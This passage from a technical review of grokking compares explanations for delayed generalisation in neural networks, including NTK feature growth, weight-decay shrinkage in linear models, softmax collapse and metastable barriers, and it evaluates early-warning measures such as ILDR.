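Very strong decay also prevents the network from fitting its training data, because the outputs can reach only a fraction Λ/(Λ + 2λ) of their targets. Separately, gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate is too large.

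### Theorems and assumptions

The residual formula is a theorem about homogeneous networks trained with squared error while the NTK stays fixed. Pracher and colleagues also prove that a residual enters the equation for how the NTK changes in any differentiable network, although its effect may be zero. They prove that Λ* is the only possible resting point of the pair of simplified equations, and that it is stable.

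The simplified equations assume that the wave stays close to an eigenvector of the NTK, that other parts of the residual have little effect on it, and that the coupling a is positive and nearly constant. Predicting the delay also requires the residual to settle quickly and a single value of Λ to mark the point of generalisation.

The assumption that the coupling is constant is doubtful when the kernel grows a lot. In the toy model with u = v, the coupling equals 2Λ, so it doubles whenever the kernel does. The assumption that the residual settles quickly is weakest for large residuals, which matter most. For example, a pattern with half its target missing has Λ = 2λ, so its residual settles at the rate 4λ, only twice as fast as weight decay shrinks the kernel.

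### Feature growth and drift along the zero-loss set

When weight decay is weak, Musat's theory and the theory that a residual makes useful features grow describe the same motion. They seem to conflict because Musat's simulation produced useful features with no training error.

Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the training outputs, so that K = JJᵀ. If every eigenvalue of K is much larger than λ, the residual is approximately −LλK⁻¹y. Homogeneity gives Jw = Lf, which is close to Ly, so the residual pushes the weights by

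−Jᵀr ≈ λJᵀK⁻¹Jw

The right-hand side is λ times the part of w that affects the training outputs. Adding the weight decay term, −λw, cancels that part and leaves −λP(w)w, the drift that Boursier and colleagues derived.

Musat's simulation enforces the exact fit directly, so it doesn't need leftover training error to provide this push. The spectral theory describes how the motion strengthens particular features.

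A residual does not always change the features. In the three-weight linear model, weight decay leaves a residual and the weights drift, but the NTK never changes. When λ = 0, the formula predicts no residual, which agrees with the earlier conclusion that regression without weight decay can grok only while the fit is incomplete.

### Why smooth growth can produce a sharp jump

A held-out prediction becomes correct when its margin rises above zero. Suppose the kernel strength Λ only increases and each held-out margin crosses zero once. Each example then has its own threshold value of Λ, and test accuracy at any moment is the share of examples whose thresholds Λ has passed.

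The jump is sharper when these thresholds are closer together. Suppose Λ starts at 0.2 and increases by 0.0001 per step. If all the thresholds lie between 0.80 and 0.82, test accuracy stays at zero for 6,000 steps and then rises to 100% within 200. If they are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.9, test accuracy rises steadily for 7,000 steps, with no plateau.

Modular addition gives some reason to expect similar thresholds. In their experiments with p = 23, Pracher and colleagues assigned cells to the training or test set according to the difference a − b, so adding the same number to both inputs leaves the split unchanged. The 161 held-out cells form seven groups of 23 that are equivalent apart from the random starting weights, so the cells in a group should become correct at similar times. Similar thresholds can produce a sharp jump without a sudden change inside the network, but Pracher and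 colleagues did not measure the individual thresholds, so it has not been established that those in their networks were close together.

### Measurements of the kernel during training

To see whether the NTK changes during the plateau, Pracher and colleagues trained a two-layer network on half of the distinct pairs for addition mod 97. They averaged the NTK over training examples with the same answer to get a 97 × 97 matrix, then rescaled it to remove changes in overall size. Periodic patterns in this matrix became sharper between steps 3,000 and 20,000, even though training accuracy was at its maximum for much of that time. The matrix's main eigenvectors came to resemble Fourier waves.

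Because of the rescaling, growth in the weights alone cannot explain the sharper pattern here, though it might in the measurements by Mohamadi and colleagues. But the rescaling also removes the absolute strength Λ, so the experiment, which covers only one run, confirms that the features become better organised but does not test the equation for their growth.

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) compared the NTK with the known Fourier features more directly. For a two-layer network trained on addition mod 29, the largest NTK eigenvalues formed two blocks of 56. The eigenvectors in the first block matched waves in a and b separately, and those in the second matched waves in a + b and a − b. The match with the sum waves scored 26.5 out of 28, compared with 1.8 for random directions.

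Waves in a and b were present before training, because the initial kernel already depends on whether two inputs share a symbol. The match with waves in their sum started low and rose smoothly, most steeply around epoch 75, when test accuracy began to climb. A transformer trained with cross-entropy showed a similar rise, although the spectral theory does not strictly apply to it.

The simplified equation predicts that Λ grows fastest at the beginning and then slows down, which fits poorly with the acceleration that Lin observed. A coupling that increases with Λ could produce that acceleration. Another possible explanation is that Lin measured the directions of the eigenvectors rather than the strength of the kernel along them, and a direction can change quickly when one eigenvalue overtakes another. Lin notes that the results are correlational, so they do not show that changing these eigenvectors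 would change the network's behaviour.

The pattern also appears outside modular addition. In *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues found that the main NTK eigenfunctions did not generalise while the network was overfitting, but later matched the relevant input bits.

The amount of change in the NTK can be misleading. Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024), in *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, found that the NTK in image classifiers moved far from its initial state well before test performance improved. The geometry of the representation, including how easily the classes could be separated, improved rapidly at the same time as test performance. Chou and colleagues used a related measure of separability on arithmetic tasks and found gradual improvement before the jump in test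 performance. Their results differ on how suddenly the representation becomes useful, possibly because the tasks were different.

### Two grids of learning rate and weight decay

Pracher and colleagues tested the predicted time scale by training 7,560 two-layer networks on addition mod 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decay strengths. Each network had 256 hidden units and trained on 368 pairs for 24,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent. They counted a run as grokking if its final training and test accuracy both exceeded 90%.

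When ηλ was small, the networks memorised the training data but did not generalise before training ended. Over a range of weak weight decays, the boundary between memorisation and grokking was close to

η = 0.00011/λ

At this boundary, ηλ times the 24,000 available steps is 2.6, so a network needed about 2.6/(ηλ) training steps to reach the grokking region. Within that region, the step at which test accuracy first reached 10% also scaled with 1/(ηλ).

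Strong weight decay caused the expected failures. In one run with λ = 0.00125, training accuracy peaked at 95% but ended at 20%. Other runs never fitted the training data.

The second grid contained 1,890 one-block transformers, one for each combination of 42 learning rates and 45 weight decay strengths, each trained for 60,000 steps. These networks were not homogeneous, but the map of outcomes had a similar shape. Among those that grokked, the median time to 80% test accuracy was 0.92/(ηλ) steps. Pracher and colleagues used 80% instead of 10% because many transformers reached 10% early and then fell back.

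The grids cover a wide range of settings, but within each grid all networks used the same data split and random seed. The grids therefore provide little evidence of how much the delay varies between random starts.

Other experiments give mixed support for the scaling. Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, trained two-layer networks on addition mod 71 with the adaptive optimiser Adam. Reducing λ from 0.0001 to 0.00001 increased the time to generalise from 174 epochs to 1,527, a factor of 8.8. Raising λ from 0.0002 to 0.0005 left the delay at about 100 epochs. Kataria, in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking*, fitted a power law to 384 configurations and found that the time varied as η^(−0.50)λ^(−0.64). On that estimate, a tenfold reduction in λ makes the delay only 4.4 times longer. This may be because a single power law averages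 over the region where stronger decay no longer helps.

Agreement with 1/(ηλ) is not specific evidence for feature growth either, because models with fixed features can have the same time scale.

### What the fitted boundary says about the theory

The theory also predicts how the boundary bends as weight decay approaches its upper limit. To compare this curve with the first grid, Pracher and colleagues fitted the starting strength, the threshold, the product ay and an overall correction to the speed, rather than measuring them inside the networks.

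The fitted values are hard to interpret as a description of feature learning. With these values, the threshold is only 0.03% above the starting strength, and the kernel grows about 25 times more slowly than the simplified equation predicts. Pracher and colleagues accept that the fit does not show how much the kernel actually grew. Over the range of weak weight decays, the observed boundary varied as λ^(−1.17) and the fitted curve as λ^(−0.90), so the simple 1/λ law lies between the two.

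The upper limit is also a weaker test than it seems. The fitted values imply a limit of 0.0007, which is the largest λ that Pracher and colleagues included in the fit. They set the lines for failed fitting and instability separately, by matching them to the observed boundaries. The experiment supports the general arrangement of the regions, but the theory did not predict their locations in advance.

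### Giving a network a better kernel early in training

If weak features cause the delay, improving them early should shorten it. Pracher and colleagues trained a deeper network, the teacher, on addition mod 97 and recorded the pattern of its NTK. They then trained 40 pairs of two-layer students. The two students in a pair had the same starting weights and data, but for the first 3,000 steps one received an extra penalty that pulled its NTK towards the teacher's pattern. After that, both trained on the same loss.

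The students that had received the penalty reached 50% test accuracy after an average of 13,528 steps, versus 20,200 for the others. The benefit therefore lasted for more than 10,000 steps after the penalty ended. Differences in starting weights or data cannot explain this benefit, because the students were paired.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between kernel structure and accuracy, but it doesn't isolate the proposed mechanism. The theory predicts that a larger initial Λ shortens the delay, but the penalty used a kernel normalised to remove its strength, so it directly changed the features' pattern, not their size. It also gave the student information from a network that had already trained on the task. Transferring embeddings from a weaker model shortened the delay too, and any theory in which useful features matter would predict both results. A more specific test would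 cancel the residual's effect on the hidden features while keeping weight decay, and check whether the features stopped developing.

### Tian's three stages of feature learning

The spectral theory takes a Fourier wave as given and asks how quickly it grows. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, asks why such waves appear in the first place. The analysis follows the gradient that reaches the hidden layer of a two-layer network trained with squared error:

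| Stage | Change in the network | Gradient at the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy learning | The output layer fits the labels with random hidden features | Mostly noise at first, then a signal about the labels |
| Independent feature learning | Each hidden unit develops its own feature | A label signal that depends only on that unit's activations |
| Interactive feature learning | Similar units move apart, and units turn to missing features | A signal about the part of the task still to learn |

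The initial noise comes from the random output weights. As the output layer learns, each hidden unit starts to receive a signal that raises its activation on a training example if the unit is already active on other examples with the same answer. Once the output layer has fitted the labels, this signal is proportional to the weight decay λ. Tian therefore describes weight decay as the learning rate of feature learning.

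During the independent stage, each hidden unit climbs an energy function:

E = ½ Σ_c (S_c)²

Here S_c is the unit's total activation on examples with answer c, after subtracting its average over all examples from each activation. Suppose there are four examples, the first two with answer A and the last two with answer B. A unit with activations (1, 1, 0, 0) has centred totals of 1 and −1, so its energy is 1. A unit with activations (1, 0, 0, 1) has centred totals of zero and no energy, because it does not distinguish the answers.

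For modular addition with an odd modulus p, Tian proves that every local maximum of this energy is a wave of a single frequency. The proof assumes that the units square their input and that the network trains on the whole table. Tian also proves that a random sample of order p log p of the p² pairs is enough to preserve the useful maxima with high probability.

The required share of the table therefore falls as p grows, and Tian's experiments followed this trend. The theorem omits a constant factor, so it can't be used to calculate how many pairs a particular table requires. At p = 113, p log p is about 530, but the networks that Varma and colleagues trained from random weights needed roughly 2,000 pairs.

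Near the boundary, maxima that generalise can coexist with maxima that memorise. With 20% of the table at p = 127, Tian found Fourier features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but a memorising solution with higher energy at 0.005. A larger learning rate can change which solution training reaches, as well as how fast it gets there. If data are scarce, prolonged training may also move a network from a generalising solution to a memorising one.

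### How the stages hold up in experiments

Xu repeated Tian's main experiment with 15 random starts. Training accuracy reached 100% by epoch 25, and test accuracy passed 50% at a median of epoch 102. Without weight decay, no network generalised within 400 epochs. The gradient at the hidden layer peaked around epoch 50, during the plateau.

Xu also tested Tian's theorem that similar units repel each other. The theorem gives the sign of the interaction between two units. Among the 200 most similar pairs, the predicted sign matched the calculated one for 86.5% at epoch 50 and 98.5% at epoch 300. This agreement is weak evidence about training, because the sign rule is an algebraic identity that holds for any activations. The mismatches must come from numerical error or from approximations in the calculation.

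Among the 200 most similar pairs, the median similarity was 0.22 at epoch 100 and 0.64 at epoch 300, so the conditions for strong repulsion developed mainly after test accuracy had begun to rise. In this experiment, the independent stage is therefore a more likely explanation for the plateau than the interactive stage.

Tian argues that lazy learning must come first because it makes the gradient informative. However, the label signal starts to appear as soon as the output layer begins to learn, before it has fitted the data. Starting the output weights at zero removes the initial noise, and in Tian's experiments this sped up feature learning, by up to ten times in deeper networks. This suggests that feature learning needs a useful gradient but not complete memorisation.

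### Agreement between the spectral theory and the three stages

Both theories predict that weight decay leaves an error after fitting, and that this error drives useful changes in the hidden features at a speed proportional to λ. In Tian's lazy stage, only the output layer learns, and the output is linear in its weights, so L = 1. The fraction of each target component that remains as error is λ/(Λ + λ), where Λ is now an eigenvalue of the output layer's kernel. This is the same as Pracher and colleagues' formula for L = 1.

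Neither theory requires weight decay in principle. Tian notes that the gradient can carry enough information before the fit is complete, for example if a high learning rate or a slow fit gives the hidden layer time to change. This agrees with the experiments in which networks grokked without weight decay.

Tian derives which features modular addition favours and how much data they need, but not how long the network takes to pass from one stage to the next. Pracher and colleagues derive how the delay depends on 1/(ηλ), but they choose the Fourier wave in advance and do not calculate the coupling or the threshold from the data. Fully predicting the delay would require both quantities.

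The effect of the output scale κ is less settled. Tian cites Kumar and colleagues as showing that a larger scale makes grokking faster, but Kumar and colleagues' regression experiments showed a longer delay. Tian's formula keeps the learning rate fixed, so a larger scale strengthens the early label signal. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by κ², so a larger scale slows feature learning instead.

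## Plateaus that need no gradual reorganisation

The spectral theory and Tian's three stages both attribute the plateau to slow changes in a network's hidden features. But a model with fixed features can have the same plateau, and the plateau's length can depend on the learning rate and weight decay in the same way. A plateau can also arise because rounding errors halt training, or because the network stays in a poor state until noise moves it out.

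### Deriving the delay in ridge regression

*To Grok Grokking* proves all three stages of grokking for a model f(x) = θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of m features and θ holds the trainable weights. The model is trained with squared error and weight decay on n examples, with n smaller than m. It fits the training data early, generalises poorly for a long period, and ends with a small test error. The theorems of Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, do not cover test error.

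The simplest case is a task whose correct answer is always zero. The training examples involve only n directions in the space of weights. The other m − n directions are unseen, because moving along them changes no training output. If the training loss has curvature h along a seen direction, each step of gradient descent multiplies the two parts of the weights by

seen part: 1 − η(h + λ)

unseen part: 1 − ηλ

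Only weight decay acts on the unseen part, which still affects the output on new inputs.

Suppose there are 1,000 random features and 100 examples, with η = 1, λ = 10⁻⁴ and starting weights of variance 1. Let the features be scaled so that a typical input has a feature vector of length 1. The squared error then starts near 1 on both training and test data. The smallest curvature h is about 0.005, so the training error falls below 0.01 within about 500 steps. The unseen directions contribute 0.9e^(−2ηλt) to the test error, which reaches 0.01 only after

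t ≈ log(0.9/0.01)/(2ηλ) ≈ 22,500 steps

Reducing λ tenfold makes this time ten times longer and barely affects the fit. Starting all the weights at zero removes the delay, because the weights then have no unseen part to shrink.

The experiments in *To Grok Grokking* used these settings with a very small nonzero target. Always answering zero would have given an error of 0.001, well below the generalisation threshold of 0.01. The fall in test error therefore reflects the model losing its random starting weights more than learning the target. Training covered only 100 of 1,000 directions, so the final solution captures only about a tenth of the target's variation. The theorem also covers stricter thresholds, but the number of examples it requires grows as the inverse square of the permitted error.

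Another experiment used a two-layer ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units and a hidden layer frozen at its random starting values. The network learned to imitate a single ReLU unit from 100 examples, and it generalised late even though its features never changed. When both layers of a smaller network were trained on the zero target, weight decay and the other settings affected the delay in a similar way.

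### Why the 1/(ηλ) law cannot settle the question

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves the linear model exactly for gradient descent with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. Some unseen directions change no output on any input, so they have no effect on the delay. In Kim's example with 60 weights, eight directions affect the training outputs, 12 affect only new inputs, and 40 affect nothing. If the weight-decay penalty is part of the loss, the time for the 12 relevant directions to shrink by a factor R is approximately

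((1 − β)/(ηλ)) log R

If weight decay instead acts on the weights directly, bypassing the momentum, the factor 1 − β disappears. With β = 0.95, that makes the delay about 20 times longer.

In the spectral theory, useful features grow at a rate proportional to the weight decay coefficient λ, because weight decay leaves a residual that enlarges them, while in ridge regression a harmful part of the weights shrinks at a rate proportional to λ. Both processes therefore take a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate, so the grids of learning rate and weight decay in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* cannot distinguish them. The effect of momentum doesn't distinguish them either, because weight decay also determines how fast a nonlinear network drifts along its zero-loss set.

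Kim's experiment on modular addition shows that the timing can be misleading. Kim trained a two-layer network on 158 of the 289 pairs for p = 17, with starting weights five times their standard size. Training accuracy reached 100% at about step 400, and test accuracy passed 90% at about step 10,500. Kim then tested 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and momentum. Among the runs that generalised in time, the delay grew as (1 − β)/(ηλ) to the power 1.01, almost exactly as the linear theory predicts.

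But Kim also identified the unseen directions at step 2,000 and tracked the weights' component along them. It shrank several times more slowly than the linear theory predicts. Kim takes this as a sign that the network's features were still changing, even though the theory, which assumes fixed features, predicted the timing correctly. All the runs used the same data split and starting weights.

Evidence from the weight norm has the same weakness. Truong and colleagues found that, at λ = 3, networks grokked at almost the same norm over a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to grok changed sevenfold. But the Fourier structure of the embeddings developed while the norm was falling, so the timing does not show which of the two mattered.

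Advocates of feature learning have a stronger reply than the argument from timing. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a network's initial kernel cannot predict most of the addition table from 30% of it, however long training lasts. Kumar and colleagues add that weight decay is neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking, whereas the ridge regression proof depends on weight decay.

### Delays in linear models without weight decay

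Linear models can also generalise late without weight decay. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied a linear model that learns a linear target from N examples with d random inputs each. When d is slightly smaller than N, the examples determine the target, but by chance they vary very little in some directions. Errors in those directions hardly affect the training loss, so gradient descent corrects them slowly. New inputs vary equally in all directions and expose the errors. With r = d/N, the delay between high training accuracy and high test accuracy is approximately

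log(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

For η = 0.01, this gives about 41 steps when r = 0.1 and 56,000 when r = 0.9. The delay grows without limit as r approaches 1. When r is above 1, some directions are missing from the training data, and without weight decay the test error never reaches zero.

Late in training, the test loss in this model is a fixed multiple of the training loss, about 380 times as large when r = 0.9. Both losses fall smoothly. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump in accuracy is an artefact of the threshold for a correct answer, as in other regression tasks, and marks no change in what the model has learned. This explanation fits the experiment of Power and colleagues less well, because the test loss there rose for most of the plateau before it fell.

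Test loss can rise during training even in a linear classifier. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, gave each example one input that reveals its label exactly and d inputs of pure noise. The model generalises if its weight b on the useful input comes to dominate its weights S on the noise. This depends on whether the noise inputs alone could separate the N training examples. In large samples, they can when d/N is above ½ but not when it is below.

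Above ½, the model keeps relying on the noise however long it trains. Below ½, S settles at a finite size while b keeps growing, so the model eventually generalises. Just below ½, however, S becomes very large before it settles. Beck and colleagues illustrate this with a version that has only two training points, where S, measured relative to the spread of the noise, settles at

log(1/(1 − 2r)) / (2(1 − r))

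This is 1.3 when r = 0.4, 3.1 when r = 0.48 and 6.2 when r = 0.499. For a test accuracy of 95%, b must be about 1.6 times S. Since b grows only as the logarithm of training time, moving r from 0.48 to 0.499 makes the wait nearly 200 times longer. This assumes that S settles quickly, which requires strong noise.

Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally happens near such critical points. The long delays near the minimum dataset size in modular addition fit this idea. But the rule in their model is unusually easy to find, because one input reveals the label perfectly. When they added noise to that input, with a spread a quarter as large as the signal, the model still generalised late, but its test accuracy never reached 100% and its test loss eventually grew.

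The choice of test data can also create a delay. In *Grokking in Linear Models for Logistic Regression*, Das, Vedantam and Lakshminarayanan (2026) trained a linear classifier on data whose best separating boundary passes through the origin. The classifier had a trainable bias, which could shift its boundary away from the origin. Grokking appeared on test points close to the best boundary and on adversarial examples constructed to fool the model, but not on ordinary test data.

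The direction of the weights settled early in their experiments, but the boundary's shift took much longer to disappear. The size of the shift is the bias divided by the weight norm. Once the bias has settled, the shift shrinks only because the norm grows, and the norm grows as log t. Halving the shift therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. This delay matters only for points near the boundary. Slow shrinkage is a less natural explanation for the delay in modular addition, where the hidden cells are a random sample from the same table as the training cells.

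Miller and colleagues needed special conditions to make linear regression grok: two training examples, three added misleading inputs, and starting weights of 0.9 on those inputs and 0.0005 on the useful one. Their Gaussian processes grokked from ordinary starting values, including on a parity task with three relevant inputs among 40. Training adjusts the kernel's length scale, which controls how close two inputs must be to count as similar, so the Gaussian processes do not strictly have fixed features. Neither the linear model nor the Gaussian processes grokked without a penalty on complexity.

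### When rounding errors halt training

Some networks remain on the plateau because the computer rounds their gradients to zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced this problem to the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities for the cross-entropy loss. It takes the exponential of every score and divides by their sum. If the correct answer leads every other answer by a margin of m, we can divide through by the largest exponential and write the correct answer's probability as

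1 / (1 + 112e^(−m))

for addition mod 113. Standard 32-bit arithmetic stores about seven significant digits, so adding a number smaller than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves exactly 1. This happens to each wrong answer's term once the margin reaches about 16. The computed probability is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the gradient on the correct score disappears. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. It begins at a margin of about 7 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 36 in 64-bit arithmetic.

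Margins become this large because enlarging the scores is an easy way to reduce the loss. In a two-layer homogeneous network, doubling the weights raises a margin of 4 to 16. If all the wrong answers have equal scores, the loss falls from about 1.1 to 0.00001 without changing any predictions. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation. Soon after training accuracy reached 100% in their networks, the weight updates pointed largely in the direction of the existing weights, with cosine similarity reaching 0.9 in the output layers.

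To test whether collapse stops generalisation, they trained networks with two hidden layers on addition mod 113 without weight decay. With enough data, test accuracy rose until collapse set in, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. With 40% of the addition table, collapse came before test accuracy had improved. Setting the gradients on the scores for the correct answers to zero by hand stopped generalisation in much the same way.

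Prieto and colleagues then tried two fixes. StableMax replaces the exponential of a score x with

x + 1 if x is at least 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x is negative

StableMax's values grow much more slowly with the score than softmax's exponentials. If the correct score is 16 and the other 112 scores are zero, softmax gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.99999, while StableMax gives it 17/129, or 13%. The loss is still large, so training continues. With StableMax, networks grokked without weight decay on three common tasks, including addition when trained on 40% of the table, and their weight norms rose substantially.

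The other fix, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weights w:

g − ((w·g)/(w·w))w

⊥Grad stops the network from reducing its loss simply by scaling up its weights. With it, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction mod 113 within 400 steps, without first overfitting. StableMax allowed the plateau to end, whereas ⊥Grad largely removed it.

These results are compatible with feature learning. In a homogeneous network, scaling all the weights leaves the relative sizes of the NTK's entries unchanged, so only changes in the weights' direction can reorganise the features. ⊥Grad keeps exactly those changes. Prieto and colleagues accept that lazy training explains an important part of the delay, and argue that softmax collapse can keep a network in the lazy regime.

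Growing scores, produced by scaling up the weights, can also explain only the start of the plateau that Nanda and colleagues analysed, because their transformer's weight norm was falling during the thousands of epochs in which the circuit formed. Collapse also doesn't explain every failure to generalise without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer still failed when trained with squared error, which does not reward ever-larger scores.

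Numerical instability may sometimes help a network grok. Thilak and colleagues (2022) attributed grokking to slingshots, which are repeated cycles of stable training and sudden loss spikes that occur with adaptive optimisers. Prieto and colleagues suggest that these spikes may interrupt softmax collapse before it is complete, which could explain why some networks grok without weight decay. Grokking does not always require slingshots, since Lyu and colleagues observed it with plain gradient descent.

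### Waiting to cross a barrier

A network might also stay on the plateau because every small change to its weights increases the total loss. Physicists call such a state metastable if a barrier separates it from a better one. Supercooled water, for example, stays liquid below its freezing point until ice begins to form.

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) applies the theory of first-order phase transitions to feature learning. In one of its tasks, the target depends on a single direction in the input, and Φ measures how strongly a neuron's weights point that way. After long training with random noise, the probability of each value of Φ is proportional to e^(−dS(Φ)), where d is the number of inputs and S is a function that depends on the data and the training settings. At first S has one minimum, at Φ = 0, so no neuron has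 learned the direction. At a critical point, two more minima, near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1, become as deep as the first. Some neurons then learn the direction while others do not, much as droplets form in a vapour.

The transition depends on the quantity

u = n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN)

where n is the number of examples, N the number of hidden neurons, σₐ² the scale of the output weights and σ² the strength of the noise. In the version of the task they analysed, the critical value is about 30. Doubling the data makes u four times larger, so a modest increase can take a network past the transition. Training time does not appear in the formula, because the theory describes networks that have already reached equilibrium. It predicts how much data a network needs, but not how long the plateau lasts.

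If noise had to carry each neuron over the barrier, the wait would grow exponentially with d, according to the usual rule from physics. For a barrier of 0.1 in S, the exponential factor would be e^10, or about 22,000, with 100 inputs and nearly 500 million with 200.

Ersoy and Wiesner did measure waiting times in their trapped linear networks. In a network with three layers, the weight-decay penalty on a feature of strength s grows as s^(2/3). Near zero this rises very steeply, so weight decay pushes a weak feature back to zero even when a strong one would lower the total loss. The average escape time τ follows

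log τ = log τ₀ + ΔE/T

where ΔE is the height of the barrier and the noise level T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If ΔE/T is 5, the barrier makes the wait about 150 times longer. Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size raises ΔE/T to 10, and the factor to 22,000. Under slow drift, halving the learning rate would only double the number of steps, and the batch size would have little effect.

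The measured times fit this formula, but the barrier's height is less certain. From the escape times, Ersoy and Wiesner inferred a height of 0.15, which is 50 times the 0.003 they calculated for the easiest route. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move. But in the standard formula, those directions mainly change τ₀, not the slope used to infer the height.

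Ersoy and Wiesner also produced a gap between training and test error by using only 25 training examples. Both errors levelled off, with the test error higher, and then fell together when the network escaped the plateau after about 1,500 epochs. They accept that researchers may be using the word "grokking" for several different mechanisms.

There is also evidence against a barrier. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that generalising states take up far more of weight space than memorising ones. The number of accessible states did not collapse during the transition from memorising to generalising, and the training loss fell steadily. Zhang and colleagues compare grokking to the slow relaxation of glass, which keeps moving towards equilibrium without crossing one large barrier.

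In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, new features appear at the transition, so it fits the view that grokking requires them. The theory conflicts only with the idea that each feature develops gradually. The smooth rise in Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss is consistent with either gradual or abrupt development, since many neurons switching abruptly at different times would produce a smooth average. Measuring each neuron separately would help distinguish the two. If neurons switch abruptly, their alignment with the useful features should fall into two groups during the plateau, with few neurons in between. The equations of He and colleagues instead predict continuous growth that accelerates.

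### Tests on copies of one run

An experimenter can test which explanation applies to a particular run by saving the network and optimiser state partway through the plateau, then continuing to train several copies under different conditions.

| Explanation | Change to the copies | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow shrinkage with fixed features | Freeze every layer except the last | Test accuracy still rises, at about the usual time |
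| Feature learning | Freeze every layer except the last | Test accuracy stays low |
| Softmax collapse | Compute the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic | A stalled run starts to improve |
| Slingshots | Switch to plain gradient descent | The spikes stop, and test accuracy stays low |
| Escape by noise | Change the order of the batches | Copies leave the plateau at widely different times |

The result of freezing the hidden layers depends on which checkpoint the experimenter uses. Late in the plateau, the features may already be good enough for the network to generalise by training only the last layer. Repeating the test from several checkpoints would show when this becomes possible. If the network fails to generalise with its hidden layers frozen, those layers still need to change, but the change could involve removing memorised components or developing useful ones.

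Kim proposes a gentler intervention, enlarging or shrinking the unseen part of the weights without changing the training outputs. In the linear model with β = 0.95 and ηλ = 10⁻⁴, doubling that part delays generalisation by about 330 steps, exactly as the theory predicts. Kim has not yet tried this on a nonlinear network, where a large change would also alter the training outputs.

Softmax collapse is the easiest explanation to check, because you can count the training examples whose computed loss is exactly zero. If there are none, higher precision is unlikely to help. If there are many, a copy of the run in 64-bit precision should improve, but only until its margins grow large enough for the loss to round to zero again.

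Testing for escape requires training many copies of the model. If the chance of escape is the same at every step, about 10% of the copies should leave the trap within a tenth of the average time, and about 5% should take more than three times the average. Under slow drift, the times should cluster together. Copies that train on all the examples at every step have no batch noise, so they should stay in the trap.

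Switching to plain gradient descent is harder to interpret because it can slow all of training. Lyu and colleagues' network took about ten million steps to generalise with plain gradient descent, so a copy that has not improved after 100,000 steps might still generalise later.

Every comparison also needs several random starts. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that networks with about 12,000 parameters, trained on addition mod 10, grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% with a weight decay of 0.1 and none with a weight decay of 1. When only about 20% of runs grok, two runs can easily differ by chance, whatever the experimenter changed between them.

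## Detecting hidden progress before test accuracy moves

Running copies of a network under different conditions can show what keeps it on the plateau, but it multiplies the compute needed for training. Someone watching a flat test curve would rather learn whether to keep training from one measurement inside the network. Excluded loss rises during the plateau, but computing it requires knowing which algorithm the network will learn. Newer progress measures require less knowledge, so they should be judged by how early they predict grokking and how often they predict it wrongly.

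### ILDR: distances between and within classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes the inter/intra-class distance ratio, which measures how well a network's features separate held-out examples with different answers. Let φ(x) be the list of features that enters the last layer, and let μ_c be the average of φ(x) over the held-out examples with answer c. Then

ILDR = B / (W + ε)

Here B is the average of ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖² over all pairs of answers, W is the average squared distance of examples from the centre of their class, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

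The ratio can rise a lot before any prediction changes. Suppose that, on a single feature, the examples of one class lie at −2 and 2 and those of a second class at −1 and 3. The centres are 0 and 1, so B = 1, W = 4 and the ratio is 0.25. If the examples then contract to −1 and 1 for the first class and to 0 and 2 for the second, the centres don't move, W falls to 1 and the ratio quadruples. A boundary halfway between the centres still misclassifies the same half of the examples.

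Golwala trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the multiplication table mod 97 and raised a flag when ILDR reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs with different random starts, the flag came 500 to 1,300 steps (950 on average) before test accuracy passed 95%. The weight norm reached its own threshold an average of 450 steps after the network had generalised, too late to serve as a warning.

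The lead overstates how early ILDR warns that test accuracy is about to move, because Golwala measured it to 95% accuracy rather than to the start of the rise. In a separate test on five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the flag already ranged from 7% to 99%, compared with about 1% by chance. ILDR also needs labelled held-out examples, and anyone who has those can plot the test loss, which Golwala did not include in the comparison.

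The lead also varies too much to predict when a network will generalise. It was 2,900 steps in a run on modular division and 14,800 in a run on permutations of five objects. With 40% of the multiplication table used for training, the flag came 500 steps after the network generalised. It could not have come before, because the network generalised at step 3,000, when Golwala took the baseline.

### What happened when the flag triggered an intervention

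Golwala also used the flag to trigger changes in the learning rate η or the weight decay λ, with three random starts for each change. The last column below shows what the 1/(ηλ) law would predict from the unchanged runs:

| Change at the flag | Average steps from flag to generalisation | Predicted by 1/(ηλ) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | |
| λ multiplied by 3 | 333 | 300 |
| η multiplied by 5 | 233 | 180 |
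| λ divided by 10 | 11,600 | 9,000 |
| η divided by 10 | 9,700 in one run; the other two did not generalise by step 20,000 | 9,000 |

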